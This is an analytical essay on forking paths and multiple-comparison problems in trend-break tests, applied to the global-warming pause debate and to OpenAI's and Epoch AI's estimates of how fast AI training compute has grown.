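Suppose AI progress has followed an unbroken trend, and an analyst plots a capability index. If the index seems to bend, the analyst tests it for a break. If it looks straight, the analyst reasons that the benchmarks have become too easy to register recent gains, and tests time horizons instead. Both decisions are sensible, and either way the analyst calculates only one p-value. An analyst who saw a bend in the index would never have thought about time horizons. Assume the analyst sees a bend in the index exactly when a test would find it significant at the 5% level, and that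 the random errors in the two series are independent. The index then produces a false positive 5% of the time, and in the other 95% of cases the time horizons produce one 5% of the time. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%, almost twice the stated rate.

Such choices are hard to notice because each seems to follow from the theory. Gelman and Loken discuss a study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The study compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. In the same year and the same journal, Durante and colleagues published a study of fertility and voting that compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Either team could defend its dates. If only pink had shown a difference, that would have fitted Beall and Tracy's theory too. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical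 ones, especially when it is as broad as "AI progress has sped up."

Gelman and Loken defend criticising researchers for what they would have done with data they never had. They acknowledge that this may seem unfair, but answer that anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted reasoning about unseen data. They also find it implausible when researchers insist that they would have analysed any data identically, because researchers who had settled every detail beforehand could have registered the plan, and other teams studying the same subject made different choices. Gelman told the American Statistical Association in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) that a full list of the analyses researchers ran is not enough to make a p-value valid, because its validity also depends on the analyses they would have run on different data.

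The forking-paths argument doesn't show that a finding is false or how far off its p-value is. Usually nobody can calculate the correct p-value, because nobody knows how the choice of analysis depended on the data.

### P-hacking, multiple comparisons and researcher degrees of freedom

Deliberate p-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05 and hiding the rest. Multiple comparisons can be made openly. A researcher who tests 20 hypotheses and reports all 20 can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Michael Wiebe, an economics student, asked in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018) whether forking paths weren't simply multiple testing. The statistical problem is the same, but the Bonferroni correction can't be applied to forking paths because there is no list of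 tests to count.

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" refers to the choices themselves. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how much these choices can increase the rate of false positives. In a real experiment with 20 undergraduates, they found that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles made people almost a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). They then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level.

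| Flexibility | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test either of two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
| Test, then add 10 observations per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender in different ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and sample size combined | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, sample size and gender combined | 30.9% |
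| All four combined | 60.7% |

Two of these have close parallels in AI trend analysis. Choosing between outcomes is like choosing between metrics, and adding observations is like waiting for more models. In another simulation, a researcher started with 10 observations per group and tested again after each new one, stopping when the result was significant or when each group had 50. The false-positive rate was 22%. An analyst who reruns a break test after every major release faces a similar problem.

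Simmons and colleagues assumed that the researcher always finds a significant result if one is available. A researcher whose choices follow the data only loosely will have a lower error rate, typically between 5% and the figures in the table.

### The choices in an AI trend analysis

An analyst looking for a trend break has at least eight choices to make.

| Choice | Options an analyst could defend |
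|---|---|
| Start date | The first model on record, the start of deep learning, the first year with enough test scores |
| End date | The newest model, or the newest one with a reliable measurement |
| Metric | Training compute, a capability index, time horizon, a single benchmark |
| Scale | The raw score, its logarithm, or another transformation |
| Model set | All models, notable models, the top ten at each date, record-setters |
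| Outliers | Keep them, drop them or give them less weight |
| Form of break | A bend, a jump, or both |
| Test criterion | F test, sup-F test, AIC, BIC |

Epoch AI's 2024 break, for example, comes from a series that starts in December 2021 and includes only record-setters, fitted with a trend line that can bend but not jump. There are good reasons for each of these choices, but also for others.

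The number of specifications grows quickly because the options multiply. Five start dates, four metrics, four model sets and two forms of break give 5 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 160 specifications. Two end dates, two treatments of outliers and three test criteria would raise the total to 1,920.

The chance that at least one of the 160 tests gives a false positive depends on how correlated their results are. If the results are perfectly correlated, the tests amount to a single test, and the chance is 5%. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95^160, or 99.97%. For correlations in between, we can use a simple model in which every pair of test statistics has the same correlation, the statistics are normally distributed, and the break date is fixed in advance.

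| Correlation between specifications | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9 between specifications, the error rate is almost five times the stated 5%. Real specifications are not all equally correlated. Moving the start date by a few months changes only a few data points, while switching from training compute to time horizons replaces all the measurements, so trying another metric probably adds more risk than trying another start date.

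The average number of false positives is 8 out of 160 at any correlation, but higher correlation concentrates them in fewer series. At a correlation of 0.9, about three quarters of series with no break produce no false positives, and the rest produce about 33 each. An analyst who tries many specifications and finds a break in dozens of them may therefore be seeing the effect of a single chance pattern in the data.

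### The global-warming pause

Climate researchers had a long dispute of this kind over whether global warming paused after 1998. That year was unusually warm because of a strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, so a trend line beginning in 1998 starts high and rises slowly. *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context* (Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2018) found 224 peer-reviewed articles that mentioned a pause or hiatus in the title or abstract. Ninety of them gave dates for the pause and named their data. These articles chose start years ranging from 1995 to 2004, usually with little or no statistical justification.

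Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, calculated how much this selection matters. They examined the period from 2001 to 2014, which the climate scientist John Fyfe and colleagues had called a slowdown. In the HadCRUT4 temperature record, warming fell from 0.17°C per decade in 1972–2000 to 0.03°C per decade in those years. If the underlying rate had not changed, a 14-year period picked at random would have had a less than 2% chance of showing such a low trend. Because the period had not been picked at random, Rahmstorf and colleagues also simulated 10,000 records of 43 years each, with steady warming and random noise. In 31% of them, at least one 14-year period had a trend as low as the real one. For NASA's temperature record, the chance was below 10% for a period picked at random and 73% for at least one period anywhere in the record.

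Even these figures understate the problem, because the simulation treated the 14-year length as fixed, when researchers had also chosen it after seeing the data.

The result also depended on whether the new trend line had to meet the old one. Many analyses fitted a new line from the start year without requiring this. In an older version of the HadCRUT data, such a line from 1998 was almost flat for several years, but the claim of "no warming since 1998" left out an upward jump between the two lines in 1998 itself. When Risbey and colleagues made the lines meet, the later one always rose by at least 0.1°C per decade.

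In *Change points of global temperature*, Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015) fitted connected straight lines to four temperature records. They estimated the number and dates of the bends from the data instead of choosing the dates by hand. The best fit in every record had three bends, around 1912, 1940 and 1970, and attempts to fit a fourth failed. Forcing an extra bend in 1998 or 2001 barely changed the fitted lines.

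A test that finds no break is informative only if it could have found one. To check this, Cahill and colleagues replaced the temperature data from 1998 to 2014 with 100 simulated versions in which warming had stopped. Their method detected the stop in 92% of them. A partial slowdown would have been harder to detect.

The later debate about faster warming shows why that limitation matters. Rahmstorf and colleagues found no significant acceleration in data up to 2016, but noted that later data might reveal one starting around 2014. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, tested data up to 2023. In HadCRUT, warming was 53% faster after 2012 than before, but the increase needed to exceed 100% to be significant after allowing for serial correlation and the search for a break date. When they ignored serial correlation, the method produced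 several spurious breaks.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun from five temperature records. They then found a bend in 2013 or 2014 in all five with over 99% confidence, using critical values that allowed for the search. Without this adjustment, the data fell short of 95% confidence. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that the tests leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment. The adjustment reduces noise but adds another set of choices.

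### Descriptions, large breaks and known causes

In Climate Lab Book's *Slowdown discussion*, Fyfe and colleagues defended the slowdown as a description, arguing that warming was slower in 2001–2014 than in 1972–2001 in every data set and by every method, and that the slowdown's statistical significance depended on the details of the analysis. This is a fair defence of a description, and anyone can likewise report, without a p-value, that the record ECI score rose faster after April 2024 than before. But anyone who forecasts by extending the faster line assumes that the underlying rate has changed, which the description alone doesn't show. Many of the pause papers had the same problem, since they took the pause as given and went on to explain it. Gelman and Loken sympathise with researchers who reply that they only reported what they found, but those researchers then can't claim statistical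 significance.

Another reply is that some breaks are too large for the choices to matter. Gelman and Loken agree that multiplicity is not a huge problem when real differences and samples are large and measurement error is small. For example, Beaulieu and colleagues found a change in warming around 1970 in all four of their records, with the later slope at least five times the earlier one. The estimated date was less stable. It was 1963 if the fitted line could jump at the break, and between 1967 and 1973 if it could only bend.

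A Bonferroni correction for 160 specifications lowers the p threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0003. With 17 points and a bend at a date fixed in advance, F would then have to reach about 22.5, instead of 4.6, for a break to be significant. Epoch AI's 2024 break has an F of about 10, well below that. The correction is too strict for closely correlated specifications, so this doesn't refute the break, but the break isn't large enough for us to ignore the choice of specification.

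A large estimated change in slope is not enough to establish a trend break, because choosing the most striking specification also tends to select the most exaggerated estimate. Durante and colleagues' voting study reported a swing of about 20 percentage points in vote intention over the menstrual cycle. Gelman and Loken took the size of this effect as a sign of noise, because polls show that very few people change their minds during a presidential campaign.

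The third reply is that a known cause can justify a break date. This is correct if the cause was identified independently of the data being tested. Beaulieu and colleagues note that a smaller change in warming would be detectable if satellites or climate models had already supplied the date. The release date of o1-preview would have helped in the same way, but only if someone had chosen it as the break date before seeing the scores.

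A cause found after the bend is much weaker evidence for the break date, because a plausible one is nearly always available. Researchers attributed the supposed warming pause to variability in the Pacific and several outside influences on the climate. These may well explain why some years were cooler, but they don't show that the long-term trend changed. AI also has many possible causes, including new chips, larger data centres, new training methods and major releases. If something important happens every eight months, no break date can be more than four months from a possible cause. Allowing for a delay between cause and effect makes a match even easier to find.

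## The 3.4-month doubling time and the slower estimates that followed

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from *AI and Compute*, an analysis OpenAI published in May 2018. Four years later, Sevilla and colleagues, whose group became Epoch AI, estimated 5.7 months. Both groups estimated compute in much the same way, but they included different models and ended their data at different dates. The difference in end dates accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates.

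### OpenAI's fifteen systems

OpenAI tracked the compute used to train a single model, which it considered the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. It plotted relatively well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough information for an estimate. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 of them. The headline comparison is between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from September 2012 that many people treat as the start of deep learning, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet.

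A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings, and the two systems appeared 60.6 months apart, so each doubling took 3.3 months. A line through these two points alone nearly reproduces the published 3.4 months. OpenAI aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error in the ratio would still leave the result between 3.1 and 3.6 months.

The selection rule looks more suspicious. Picking models that used a lot of compute makes sense for studying the frontier, and it doesn't bias the slope as long as the rule is equally strict every year. If the rule gets stricter over time, growth looks too fast. In an appendix, OpenAI lists six recent results that it left out of the trend, all of which used modest amounts of compute. One is *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000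 of what AlphaGo Zero used four months later. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) A line from AlexNet to the transformer would have a doubling time of 14 months.

OpenAI wrote that the six results were not material to its quantitative analysis. We can check this using the post's compute figures for eleven of the 15 systems and a twelfth, for AlphaGo Zero, that we can calculate from the 300,000-fold ratio. We fitted a line to these twelve, then changed the set and refitted it, with the following results.

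| Models in the fit | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| The twelve systems | 3.3 |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 |
| Without DQN | 3.7 |
| Without either | 4.2 |
| The twelve plus the transformer | 3.8 |
| The twelve plus all six low-compute results | 3.3 |

DQN, a DeepMind system from 2013 that learned to play Atari games, used about 1/200 of the compute that AlexNet had used a year earlier. A very low point early in a series steepens the trend line just as a very high point at the end does, and DQN affects the slope here about as much as AlphaGo Zero does.

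Adding only the transformer lengthens the doubling time, but adding all six low-compute results brings it back to 3.3 months. The other five date from 2013 and 2014, and most used very little compute, so they lower the early part of the trend line too. OpenAI was right that leaving the six out made little difference, although the effect could easily have been large. None of these variants gives a doubling time close to 5.7 months.

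### Eras drawn by eye and the 2019 addendum

OpenAI also divided the history into four eras that it said one could "roughly see" in the graph. Before 2012, researchers seldom trained on graphics chips (GPUs). From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, but adding more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers got past that limit with specialised chips and with methods such as processing very large batches of data at once.

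OpenAI did not test whether the trend changed at any of these boundaries, and its single growth rate covers the last three eras. The eras matter more for the forecast than for the fit, because if compute grew as researchers removed one bottleneck after another, extending the trend assumes they will keep removing bottlenecks at the same pace. OpenAI gave reasons why they might, including new AI chips and the possibility of combining several methods of running chips in parallel. It thought the trend could last several more years, but wrote that past trends cannot show how long this one will continue.

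In November 2019 OpenAI extended the series back to 1959, adding ten papers, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Compute in these older results doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, and the 3.4-month trend began around 2012. The older estimates are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, but the break is so large that this hardly matters. A two-year doubling time corresponds to a slope of 0.15 OOMs a year, and OpenAI's later slope of 1.06 is seven times as steep. Even with a doubling time of 5.7 months after 2012, the slope would have quadrupled. The later dispute was about how fast compute grew after the break.

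### Lyzhov's objection

Growth soon fell behind the 3.4-month trend. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data in 2021 and argued that growth had stalled after OpenAI's post appeared. The most compute-intensive model of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or about 0.6 of a doubling in 31 months. A 3.4-month doubling time would have meant about nine doublings, and almost 600 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, by mid-2020. Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

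This comparison starts from an exceptionally high point, like measuring global warming from the hot year of 1998. AlphaGo Zero lies about 11 times above the line fitted to the twelve OpenAI systems. GPT-3 fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 400 if the forecast starts from AlphaGo Zero, but by a factor of about 30 if it starts from the fitted line. Growth had clearly dropped below OpenAI's trend by 2020, but "stalled" describes the record for training compute better than it describes the typical large model.

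### The same window with twice as many models

To find out why their result differed from OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues split their larger dataset at the point where OpenAI's ended. OpenAI's data runs from AlexNet to DeepMind's AlphaZero. The text of Sevilla and colleagues' paper dates AlphaZero to December 2018, but their calculations use the correct date, December 2017.

| Window | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Fitted compute, start to end (FLOP) |
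|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 | 10^16 to 10^21 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 | 5 × 10^19 to 10^23 |
| Whole period | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 | 8 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^22 |

Over the period OpenAI studied, a dataset with twice as many models gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the original 3.4, so OpenAI described that period about as well as the data allowed. But the interval around the 3.7-month estimate runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which also includes 5.7. Because OpenAI published its estimate without an interval, readers couldn't see that the data up to 2017 were also compatible with a much slower trend.

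The table's doubling times of 3.4, 3.7 and 5.7 months correspond to slopes of 1.06, 0.98 and 0.63 OOMs a year. Changing the model set while keeping the same window accounts for about a fifth of the fall in slope, and extending the window to 2022 accounts for the rest. Differences in measurement contributed little at this stage, because Sevilla and colleagues followed the estimation methods in OpenAI's appendix.

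### How the whole can be slower than both parts

Compute doubled every 3.7 months in one window and every 4.5 months in the next, but the doubling time over both is 5.7 months, longer than either, because the two trend lines don't meet. The early line ends at 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts in the same month at 5 × 10^19, which is 20 times lower, a level break of −1.3 OOMs.

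Suppose, for example, that a series has the values 0, 1 and 2 OOMs in its first three years and 1, 2 and 3 in the next three. It rises by 1 OOM a year in each half. A single least-squares line fitted to all six points rises by only 0.49 OOMs a year, because the drop in the middle cancels two years of growth and flattens the line.

We can calculate the effect more exactly for the real data. When a series is split into two windows, the least-squares slope of the whole is a weighted average of the slope within the early window, the slope within the later window, and the slope of the line joining their centres. If models are spread evenly within each window, the centres are 4.7 years apart. The fitted compute rises from about 10^18.5 FLOP at the first centre to 10^21.35 at the second, which is 2.85 OOMs, or 0.61 OOMs a year.

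| Component | Slope (OOMs/year) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Within the early window | 0.98 | 11% |
| Within the later window | 0.80 | 15% |
| Between the centres | 0.61 | 74% |

The weights depend on each component's share of the variation in release dates, and most of that variation is between the windows. The weighted average is 0.68 OOMs a year, a doubling time of 5.3 months. That is close to the published 5.7 months, and the difference probably comes from rounding and uneven release dates.

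Most of the slowdown in the 5.7-month figure comes from the drop between the two lines, so the figure doesn't show that growth within the later years was that slow. Judging from the published intervals, the drop of 1.3 OOMs has a standard error of about 0.65, which puts it about two standard errors from zero. That is borderline at the 5% level even if we treat December 2017 as a date fixed in advance. The evidence for a change in slope is weaker still, since the later slope is lower by 0.17 OOMs a year, with a standard error of about 0.23.

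### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. In the first, training compute followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until December 2017 and about every five months after that. In the second, a separate group of very large models, beginning with the first version of AlphaGo, split off from the main trend in late 2015. On this view, OpenAI combined the two groups, and the combined trend rose faster than the trend for ordinary models because the very large models appeared near the end of the data.

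They prefer the second explanation because it better predicts what happened after 2017, when Lyzhov had found the single trend did not continue, and because a sudden change in funding would explain the giant models. The data for ordinary models partly support this explanation. Without the large-scale group, the doubling time is 4.5 months before December 2017 and 4.2 months after it, so growth did not slow.

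Even after the split, the ordinary models' doubling time over the whole period is 5.7 months, slower than in either window, because their fitted level still drops in December 2017, from 10^20 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The split only reduces the drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of five. The single-trend explanation is also incomplete, since a slowdown from 3.7 to 4.5 months cannot by itself produce an average of 5.7.

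For the same reason, Sevilla and colleagues go too far when they write that either the longer period or the separation of the large models is enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's estimate. Extending the period raises the estimate from 3.7 to 5.7 months. Separating the large models raises it from 3.7 to 4.5 months over OpenAI's shorter period, but doesn't change it over the longer one. They also sorted models into the two groups by eye before choosing a numerical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

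### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017, have an outsized effect on the estimated doubling times. They were the first models to exceed 10^23 FLOP, by the estimates of the time. According to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), they used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model.

How much such a point affects the slope depends on where the series starts and ends. In a window that closes in December 2017, the two models are at the far right, where each point has the most influence, and they make the line much steeper. In a window that runs to 2022, they are close to the average release date and have almost no effect on the slope. If the series starts with the AlphaGo systems, the same two models are near the beginning and make later growth look slow. Analysts can therefore get a fast or a slow trend from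 the same measurements without excluding anything.

The compute estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have changed, however. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues still put both models above 10^23 FLOP. A later Epoch AI analysis of all notable models since 2010 lists them at 3.4 × 10^20 and 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP respectively, more than 290 and 150 times lower.

A narrower definition of training compute could explain a change of this size. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself. Systems of this kind run their neural network hundreds of times to choose a single move, while training the network once on the resulting position takes about as much compute as three runs. Counting only the training updates, and not the games, could therefore cut the total by a factor in the hundreds. Either definition can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. An estimate of how much hardware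 DeepMind needed should include the games, but a comparison with AlexNet, which learned from a ready-made set of photographs, might leave them out.

The choice greatly affects whether growth appears to have slowed. The table compares AlexNet, AlphaGo Zero and xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. The doubling times come from simply joining the points.

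| Estimate used for AlphaGo Zero | AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP (implied by OpenAI's ratio) | 3.3 months | 7.9 months |
| 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP (Epoch AI's later figure) | 5.8 months | 4.7 months |

Growth slowed by more than half after 2017 if we use the high estimate for AlphaGo Zero, but sped up if we use the low one. The doubling time from AlexNet to Grok 4 is 5.1 months either way, because that calculation doesn't include AlphaGo Zero.

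A fitted line is less sensitive to a single compute figure than a line through two points. Using the lower figure for AlphaGo Zero lengthens the doubling time for the twelve OpenAI systems from 3.3 to 4.0 months. If the models in Sevilla and colleagues' early window are spread evenly, lowering the figures for both AlphaGo models would lengthen that window's doubling time from 3.7 to roughly 4.4 months and remove nearly half of the drop at the end of 2017. Part of the break that their two interpretations were meant to explain may therefore come from how people counted the compute of these two models.

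### Who extrapolated the figure

OpenAI has not revised the 3.4-month doubling time it published. The figure is still a fair summary of the 15 systems it came from, but it is unreliable when extrapolated past 2017.

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a prominent extrapolation of training costs. It assumed a 3.4-month doubling time, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Lohn and Musser concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made this rate unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun.

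Lohn and Musser's conclusion follows almost directly from the growth rate they assumed. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings. If chips did not get cheaper, that would take five years at 3.4 months per doubling and more than eight at 5.7. Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last, but their argument is much weaker evidence about whether compute could keep growing at half that speed.

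### The current growth rate

Recent estimates are close to the slower figure. Epoch AI's regression estimate for 428 notable models released since 2010 is 4.7x a year, although its headline figure is 4.4x. Its November 2026 estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

| Series | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.7x | 4.3x to 5.2x | 5.4 months (5.0 to 5.7) |
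| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x | 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0) |
| OpenAI's 2018 trend | 11.5x | none given | 3.4 months |

The two modern series have different start dates and model sets but give similar rates, and OpenAI's rate falls well outside both intervals. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero onward, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP, nearly 50,000 times as much as Grok 4. However, the intervals assume that the compute estimates are unbiased, and many estimates for recent frontier models are indirect.

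The newest part of the series is also hard to interpret. A year after its release, Grok 4 still had the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of known models, while a trend of 5x a year would imply a run five times as large by then. Either growth has slowed or someone has trained a larger model without publishing enough to estimate its compute, and the public data don't show which.

Chip sales and compute spending are growing more slowly than training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that total spending on compute, including the cost of serving users, is rising 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Individual training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if developers use a larger share of their chips for each run or let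 it run longer, but they can't keep increasing either one indefinitely.

Epoch AI has roughly estimated when one of these limits will take effect. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier models will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x, a doubling time of 6.5 months. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once.

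## How Epoch AI divided the history of training compute into eras

In the paper that reported the 5.7-month doubling time, Sevilla and colleagues also divided the history of training compute into three eras. Their main claims were that compute grew slowly until about 2010 and much faster once deep learning took hold, and that a separate group of very large models appeared above the main trend in late 2015.

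| Era | Models in the fit | Slope (OOMs/year) | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 0.2 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep Learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 regular-scale | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-Scale, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale | 0.4 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Epoch AI chose the period and the models for each row, then fitted a separate straight line to the logarithm of compute. It did not search for break dates or test whether fewer lines would be enough. The intervals therefore cover only the uncertainty in each slope, given the chosen boundaries, and not the uncertainty about the boundaries themselves.

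The middle row also seems to contain a mistake. Its fitted compute rises from 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take five or six years at that slope, but the row covers twelve. Part of the row probably comes from a fit that stopped around 2015. A more detailed table in the same paper gives a doubling time of 5.6 months for 77 regular-scale models from 2010 to 2022, with a narrower interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months.

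### The boundary at 2010

Sevilla and colleagues started the deep learning era in 2010 rather than with AlexNet in 2012, mostly for historical reasons. By 2010, researchers were already training large models on graphics chips, some networks had up to nine hidden layers (AlexNet had eight), and speech recognition researchers were starting to adopt the approach. Sevilla and colleagues said the exact start was unclear and tried both dates on the full set of models.

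| Boundary | Doubling time before (months) | Doubling time after (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 (16.2 to 31.3) | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) |
| 2012 | 19.6 (15.6 to 25.0) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.7) |

The slopes barely change, but this is a weak check, because moving the boundary reassigns only seven of 117 models. The fitted levels are better evidence for the date. Both pairs of lines cross around 2009 when extended, so a bend near 2010 needs little or no jump. Putting the break in 2012 leaves a gap of more than a factor of ten between the lines.

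Judging from the published intervals, the change in slope is about ten standard errors. That corresponds to an F statistic of around 100, compared with a 1% critical value of about 13 for a break whose date was chosen by searching the data. Errors in the compute estimates couldn't plausibly explain the change, because the estimates would have to drift upward by nearly six orders of magnitude between 2010 and 2022 to make an unchanged trend look like this one.

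It is less certain whether growth sped up abruptly or gradually. Nineteen models spread over 58 years are too few to tell, and Sevilla and colleagues did not fit a curve to check.

### The large-scale models

To reproduce the large-scale group they had picked by eye, the authors compared the logarithm of each model's compute with that of models published at around the same time:

Z = (log C − average of neighbours) / standard deviation of neighbours

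Epoch AI counted models with Z above 0.76 as large-scale. It chose this threshold and the one for excluding unusually small models in the same way. In one place the paper defines neighbours as models within a year and a half, and in another as models within two years.

A threshold of 0.76 is low, because 22% of points in a single bell-shaped distribution lie at least that far above the average. The dataset has 79 models from 2016 to 2022, so about 18 would exceed the threshold even without a separate group, and the paper counts 19. There was also no clear gap between the groups, since the paper lists 13 models that could reasonably go in either one.

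The rule also can't show when the large-scale era began. Because Z compares each model with its neighbours, some models in every period, including the 1990s, will score above 0.76. Sevilla and colleagues applied the threshold only from about 2016, so they assumed the era's start date.

They did test other thresholds.

| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time (months) | Doubling time of the rest (months) |
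|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 |

The estimated growth rates don't depend much on where the authors drew the line between the two groups. But the authors assumed two groups in every row, so these results don't show that there were two.

A more direct check is to keep the large models in the data. For all models together, the doubling time was 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and 6.7 months from 2016 to 2022. The difference in slope is less than one standard error. The fitted level rises about threefold at the boundary, which is small compared with the scatter. These data contain little sign of a new era when the models aren't split into two groups.

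Epoch AI's best argument for the split was that companies seemed to have become willing to spend far more than earlier trends implied. It cited rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. But it also said that outsiders can't easily tell whether these projects were a new category or the continuation of a trend.

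Later data weaken the case further. In the data available in 2022, the record for training compute seemed to jump in late 2015. The fitted line for record-setters ended near 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the next line started at 4 × 10^21. But Epoch AI's later list of notable models since 2010 includes SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, at 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP. AlphaGo Fan, the October 2015 system that supposedly opened the new era, used only about a quarter more, at 3.8 × 10^20. If there was a jump, on this list it came in the second half of 2014, when the record rose about ninetyfold, which is too early for AlphaGo Fan to have started it.

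In a summary of their paper, Sevilla and colleagues called the three eras one of its "more speculative" contributions and asked how anyone could be sure the large-scale trend wasn't noise.

### The 2024 reanalysis

Two years later Epoch AI went back to the question with 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, more than three times as many as the 2022 paper had for those years. This time the analysts compared four curves:

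- a straight line (simple exponential growth)
- a line with one bend
- a line that can both bend and jump
- hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising

Epoch AI chose the break dates that gave the lowest BIC, requiring at least ten models on each side of a break. It also ran a chi-squared test of each curve against the straight line, refitted everything to 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and used tenfold cross-validation. Cross-validation fits the curve to nine tenths of the data and measures its error on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held out each time.

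Because the data start in 2010, this work could not test the first boundary. It could test whether anything changed afterwards. The results for all notable models were:

| Curve | BIC compared with straight line | p-value | Resamples in which it had the lower BIC | Cross-validation error | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | | | 3.27 | 4.1x |
| Bend | +6.2 | 0.011 | 42% | 3.27 | 5.6x |
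| Bend and jump | +9.5 | 0.008 | 46% | 3.28 | 4.6x |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 0.077 | 24% | 3.24 | |

The straight line has the lowest BIC, even though the chi-squared test gives p-values of about 0.01 for both kinds of break. The two measures disagree because BIC's penalty for 333 models is 5.8 points per parameter, or 11.6 for a bend and its date. A p-value of 0.011 with two extra parameters corresponds to an improvement in fit of only 9.1 points. (The published BIC scores imply even less, about 5.4.)

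The p-value is also too low because it doesn't account for the search for a break date. The critical values for a searched date are 9.11 at the 5% level and 7.58 at the 10% level. By these thresholds, the improvement in fit is borderline if we calculate it from the p-value and not significant if we calculate it from the BIC scores.

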